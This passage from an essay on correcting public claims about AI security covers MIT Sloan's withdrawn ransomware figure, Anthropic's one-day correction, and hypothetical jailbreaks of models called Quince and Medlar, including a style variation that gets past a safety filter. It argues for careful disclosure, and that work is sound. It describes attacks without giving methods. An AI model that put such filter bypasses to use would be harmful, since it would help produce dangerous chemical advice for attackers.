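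Library Learning Space reports that COPE doesn't want editors to delay because a university is still investigating or the authors won't cooperate, but that it set no deadline. The lack of a deadline is harder to defend for a claim about AI safeguards, because customers may be relying on the claim every day. The 2022 CVE policy shows that a body can promise a first decision within about eight business days and allow extensions for hard cases. COPE also recommends crediting the people who raised the concern, if they agree.

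An expression of concern would also suit many jailbreak claims. When a reader tells the researcher that her Quince results may have come from another model, the researcher could post a warning that afternoon and spend the next two weeks checking.

Authors can withdraw a paper from arXiv, the site where many machine-learning papers first appear, but earlier versions stay readable. Readers can still check what the authors originally claimed, though someone with a direct link to the first version may not notice the withdrawal.

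Many claims about AI vulnerabilities appear on company websites or in working papers, where no journal editor is responsible for them. In two cases from 2025, institutions handled mistakes in such claims very differently.

### A ransomware figure without evidence

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The working paper was dated 10 April and carried the name of MIT's Sloan School of Management. Two of its four authors worked at MIT and the other two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

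The claim spread quickly. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) repeated it in the second quarter of the year. In September, Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) put the figure at 80.83% of 2,800 incidents and said it came from "comprehensive, real-world data". The two decimal places probably helped the claim spread, because they made it look as if someone had carefully examined each attack.

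By late October, security researchers were objecting in public. Gooding (2025) reported that the paper cited CISA advisories as evidence, although none mentioned AI. Kevin Beaumont, an incident responder, wrote that attackers mostly got in by old methods, using stolen passwords or unpatched devices. (Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him at length.) Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

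MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper from its website and announced that a revised version was coming, Techzine reports. The paper had been public for more than six months before the criticism.

The promise of a revised version doesn't tell readers whether the 80% was slightly too high or had no basis at all. Removing the document stops new readers from being misled, but it also stops them from checking whether the critics were fair. Techzine had to point its readers to an archived copy. A more useful notice might have been:

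> We withdraw our claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. The government advisories we cited don't mention AI. We don't know the true share.

The third sentence matters because the objections didn't establish a true share either. Beaumont went further than the lack of evidence warranted when he wrote that ransomware using generative AI "is not a thing". He may have been right about the incidents he had seen up to 2025, but the claim can go out of date, so anyone quoting it should give its date.

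In March 2026, Sivesind's article still presented the withdrawn paper's 80.83% figure as fact. MIT can't edit another publisher's website, but researchers who withdraw a paper can search for articles that repeat its claims and ask the editors to add a note.

### A correction within a day

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which hackers used its Claude models. It called the hackers GTG-1002 and was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The announcement, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), originally gave the attack's peak speed as "thousands of requests per second".

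The day after announcing that hackers had made thousands of requests per second, Anthropic corrected the claim to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At 2,000 requests per second, the hackers would have made 7.2 million in an hour, while at five per second they would have made 18,000. The longer report that accompanied the announcement had given a rate of "multiple operations per second" from the start, so a careful reader could have noticed the contradiction.

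The note at the foot of Anthropic's announcement gives the date, the old wording and the new wording, so readers can see exactly what changed. They can also work out that other claims, such as the estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work, stayed the same. Anthropic could have improved the note by putting it next to the corrected sentence and naming whoever spotted the error.

Even a one-day delay left some readers with the original wording. Fortune (2025) used the corrected wording on 14 November, but the AI Incident Database's copy of a different outlet's report still had the original in March 2026. The journalist who wrote that report had quoted Anthropic accurately. Anthropic presumably knew which news organisations it had briefed and could have emailed them the correction.

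Anthropic had to change only one phrase, and its main account still held. Siegel and colleagues had put the disputed figure in their paper's subtitle, so there was much less left to publish without it. Given this difference, it would be unfair to conclude from these cases that Anthropic is more honest than MIT.

### Rebuttals that improve the exploit

A correction about ransomware statistics can safely explain everything. A correction about a jailbreak sometimes can't.

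If someone posts a jailbreak for Quince 4 that fails because of a small mistake in the prompt, a critic who publicly explains the mistake shows every reader how to fix the exploit. She can instead report that it failed in all 200 attempts on a named version of the model, which makes a success rate above about 1.5% unlikely, and send the explanation privately to the developer, who needs to know that a small change might make the jailbreak work.

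The same applies to harmful answers. If a newspaper reports that a model produced working instructions for a nerve agent, a chemist may be able to show that they wouldn't work. The public should be told this, because the danger was smaller than reported, but only a very small group needs to know which step was wrong.

Developers also have to be careful, because rebutting a claim by describing what a classifier detected tells attackers what to avoid. A company can usually make its case by publishing the number of attempts it blocked and letting an outside specialist see the rest.

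### Taking back the word "fixed"

Suppose in June a tester finds a variation of the writing style that gets past the filter Medlar's developer added in April. Medlar's customers need to know that the repair has failed, but only people who can fix or check the model need to know how. The developer can therefore first withdraw its claim that the problem was repaired, then describe the variation in general terms after a second repair.

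Even announcing that a repair has failed, without giving details, may encourage attackers. It is reasonable to wait three days before announcing anything if the developer can switch on a rough block in that time, but customers should hear immediately if the next repair will take two months. A chemical supplier that uses Medlar to answer customers' questions could add its own filter or turn the chatbot off, but only if it is told that the safeguard isn't working.

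The developer may refuse to withdraw its claim because it disagrees or is embarrassed. The finder can then publish a short statement disputing the repair, giving her success rate and test date but not her method. A register could show both positions side by side, as the CVE catalogue does.

Confidentiality agreements can prevent public corrections. Someone in Anthropic's or OpenAI's weapons bounty needs permission to publish findings, so she might have to stay silent if the company wrongly tells customers that a jailbreak no longer works. In August 2026, the CVE Program addressed a related problem by requiring each numbering authority to offer a way to request a number without accepting terms that restrict publication of a record. An authority that doesn't comply loses its right to handle the request first. AI companies could add a similar exception to their bounties, always allowing participants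 to state publicly that a claimed repair has failed, as long as they don't explain how.

Careful wording makes such withdrawals rarer. "On 20 April, Medlar 2 refused all ten test requests" is a weaker claim than "Medlar 2 is fixed", but it stays true even if someone later finds a variation that works. A developer could also state which version of the model a repair applies to and, after each change to the model, treat the claim as lapsed until someone reruns the tests. Hosted models change often, so this would take regular work, but automatic tests could do most of it.

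### Exploits that people have already copied

Withdrawing a paper doesn't remove the copies of its code that people have already downloaded. If 300 people downloaded a working exploit on the first day, taking it down on the second protects only against those who hadn't downloaded it yet. Taking it down can still be worthwhile, because someone who finds a dead link may lose interest. But the developer should plan its repair assuming that attackers have the code.

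A false claim should stay readable under a clear notice, so that people can see what was wrong with it. But when a paper contains a working exploit that its authors regret publishing, people can still get the exploit from any earlier version left readable, and a notice that mentions it would draw attention to it. The authors should ask the site to remove the files if its rules allow that, post a version without the exploit, and leave a short notice in place of the original. A rejected CVE record keeps its number and the reason for rejection but not the details, which suits this case better than an ordinary mistake.

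The wording of that notice is a compromise between explaining the removal and not helping attackers. "Removed because the prompts in the appendix still work on three models" would send readers searching for old copies. "Removed at the authors' request" could make them suspect fraud. "We removed one appendix for security reasons, and the results are unchanged" is short and true, and gives an attacker little help. The authors can send the full explanation to the affected developers.

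Faulty exploit code can also harm defenders. A security team may use a published exploit to test its own systems, and if the code has a mistake, a vulnerable system may pass. An author who finds such a mistake should contact the people known to have copied the code. Publishing corrected code would solve the problem for defenders but might give attackers a working exploit. Until the vulnerability is fixed, the author should send the corrected version only to people she can identify.

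### A model notice

Suppose that, in the Quince example, Quince's developer finds from its logs that an older model wrote four of the 31 answers, and another tester gets past Medlar's repair. The researcher might then correct her report as follows.

> This notice of 9 June corrects my report of 21 April, which is still available below with the errors marked. I also withdraw my statement that Medlar 2 has been repaired, because its new filter doesn't stop a variation of the style I described. I advise against relying on Medlar 2 to refuse requests for harmful chemical advice. My report also said that Quince 4 answered 31 of 40 requests. The correct number is 27, because an older model wrote the other four answers. Quince 4 wrote all nine of the answers that a chemist considered dangerous, and my original results for Medlar 2 and Sloe 1 haven't changed. Quince 4 refused all 60 new requests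 I tried on 5 June, including the variation. I told both developers on 2 June, and Medlar's switched on a temporary block yesterday. I have also written to the archive that holds my data and to two newspapers that quoted the wrong number. I'm withholding the style, the variation, the prompts and the answers. I will describe the variation in general terms when Medlar's developer has repaired its model, or on 1 August if that comes first. I thank Quince's developer, which found the counting error, and the tester who found the variation and prefers not to be named.

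The notice starts with Medlar because readers may have to act on that part. The counting error matters less, since correcting it lowers Quince's measured rate from 78% to 68% but doesn't change the number of dangerous answers. If researchers fixed such a small error silently, anyone who compared the old and new versions would wonder what else had changed.

The date in the withheld part prevents the developer from delaying the description forever. This deadline applies only to naming the general kind of technique, and the exploit itself might never be published.

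She could also shorten the notice for other readers. The archive's staff need to know which four rows of data to mark, and the newspapers need one sentence to paste under their articles.

### Do corrections punish honesty?

A researcher who corrects her own mistake draws attention to an error that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. If employers and bounty programmes count corrections against people, the most careful researchers could end up with the worst records.

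Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher loses one unit of reputation if she corrects her own error and five if someone else exposes it. If the chance of exposure is 10%, she loses an average of 0.5 units by staying silent, which is less than she would lose by correcting the error. Correction becomes better for her reputation once the chance of exposure is above 20%. If colleagues treated corrections more kindly and the loss from correcting fell to half a unit, the threshold would fall to 10%. This leaves out conscience, which matters to many people, but it suggests that kinder treatment and more frequent checks would both encourage corrections.

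Notices can limit the damage to an author's reputation by stating what kind of error occurred. COPE's grounds for retraction include fraud, fictitious authorship and the undisclosed use of AI, so readers who see only the word "retracted" may suspect the worst. A specific explanation, such as "I counted four answers from the wrong model", removes that suspicion. A bounty programme can help by letting finders keep their rewards when they report honest mistakes in their own work. Demanding the money back could discourage other finders from reporting theirs.

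More frequent checks need people willing to do them, but researchers rarely gain recognition for a failed replication. In 2025, Schaeffer and other researchers proposed that machine-learning conferences create a track for refutations. A paper in this track would count as a publication, which matters to young researchers looking for jobs. The track would also give the original authors a reason to find their own mistakes before someone else does.

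Refutations of AI security claims would need special rules. To refute a claim that a model is safe, someone usually has to break the model, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did when they defeated most of the published defences they tested. If a company uses the broken defence in a product, the refutation is also a new exploit, so the researchers should tell the company before they submit it, and reviewers would need to see the evidence in confidence. To refute a claim that a model is vulnerable, researchers only have to report failed attempts to reproduce the attack. These reports are much safer to publish, but the original authors can reply that the developer has since changed the model.

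A refutations track could also become another contest for prestige, with researchers attacking famous papers and ignoring obscure ones that a few companies rely on. Organisers could reduce this by accepting careful replications whatever their result, so that a researcher who confirms a claim gets the same credit as one who overturns it. They could also publish the original authors' reply alongside each refutation, since the refutation may be wrong.

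Conferences are too slow to protect customers, because a paper can take months to be published after submission, and by then the model may have changed or an attacker may have found the same weakness. Anyone who discovers that a safety claim is false should therefore tell the people who made it right away, before writing a conference paper, so that they can put a notice on the original page.
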